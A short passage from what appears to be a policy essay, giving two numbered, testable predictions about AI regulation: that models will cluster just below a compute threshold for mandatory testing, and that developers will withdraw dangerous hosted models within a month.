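5. If a law requires independent testing above a fixed amount of training computation, models will cluster just below that amount. Most of them will come from companies behind the leaders, which probably cannot stay at the frontier without crossing the line. A smooth spread of models on both sides would count against this, provided there are enough of them to tell.

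6. Where a developer confirms after release that a hosted model has a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards, it will usually restrict or withdraw the model within a month. Here the environmental record should be a poor guide, because agencies and courts rarely stop a finished project. If developers usually leave such models fully available for longer, AI releases are harder to reverse than the technology suggests.
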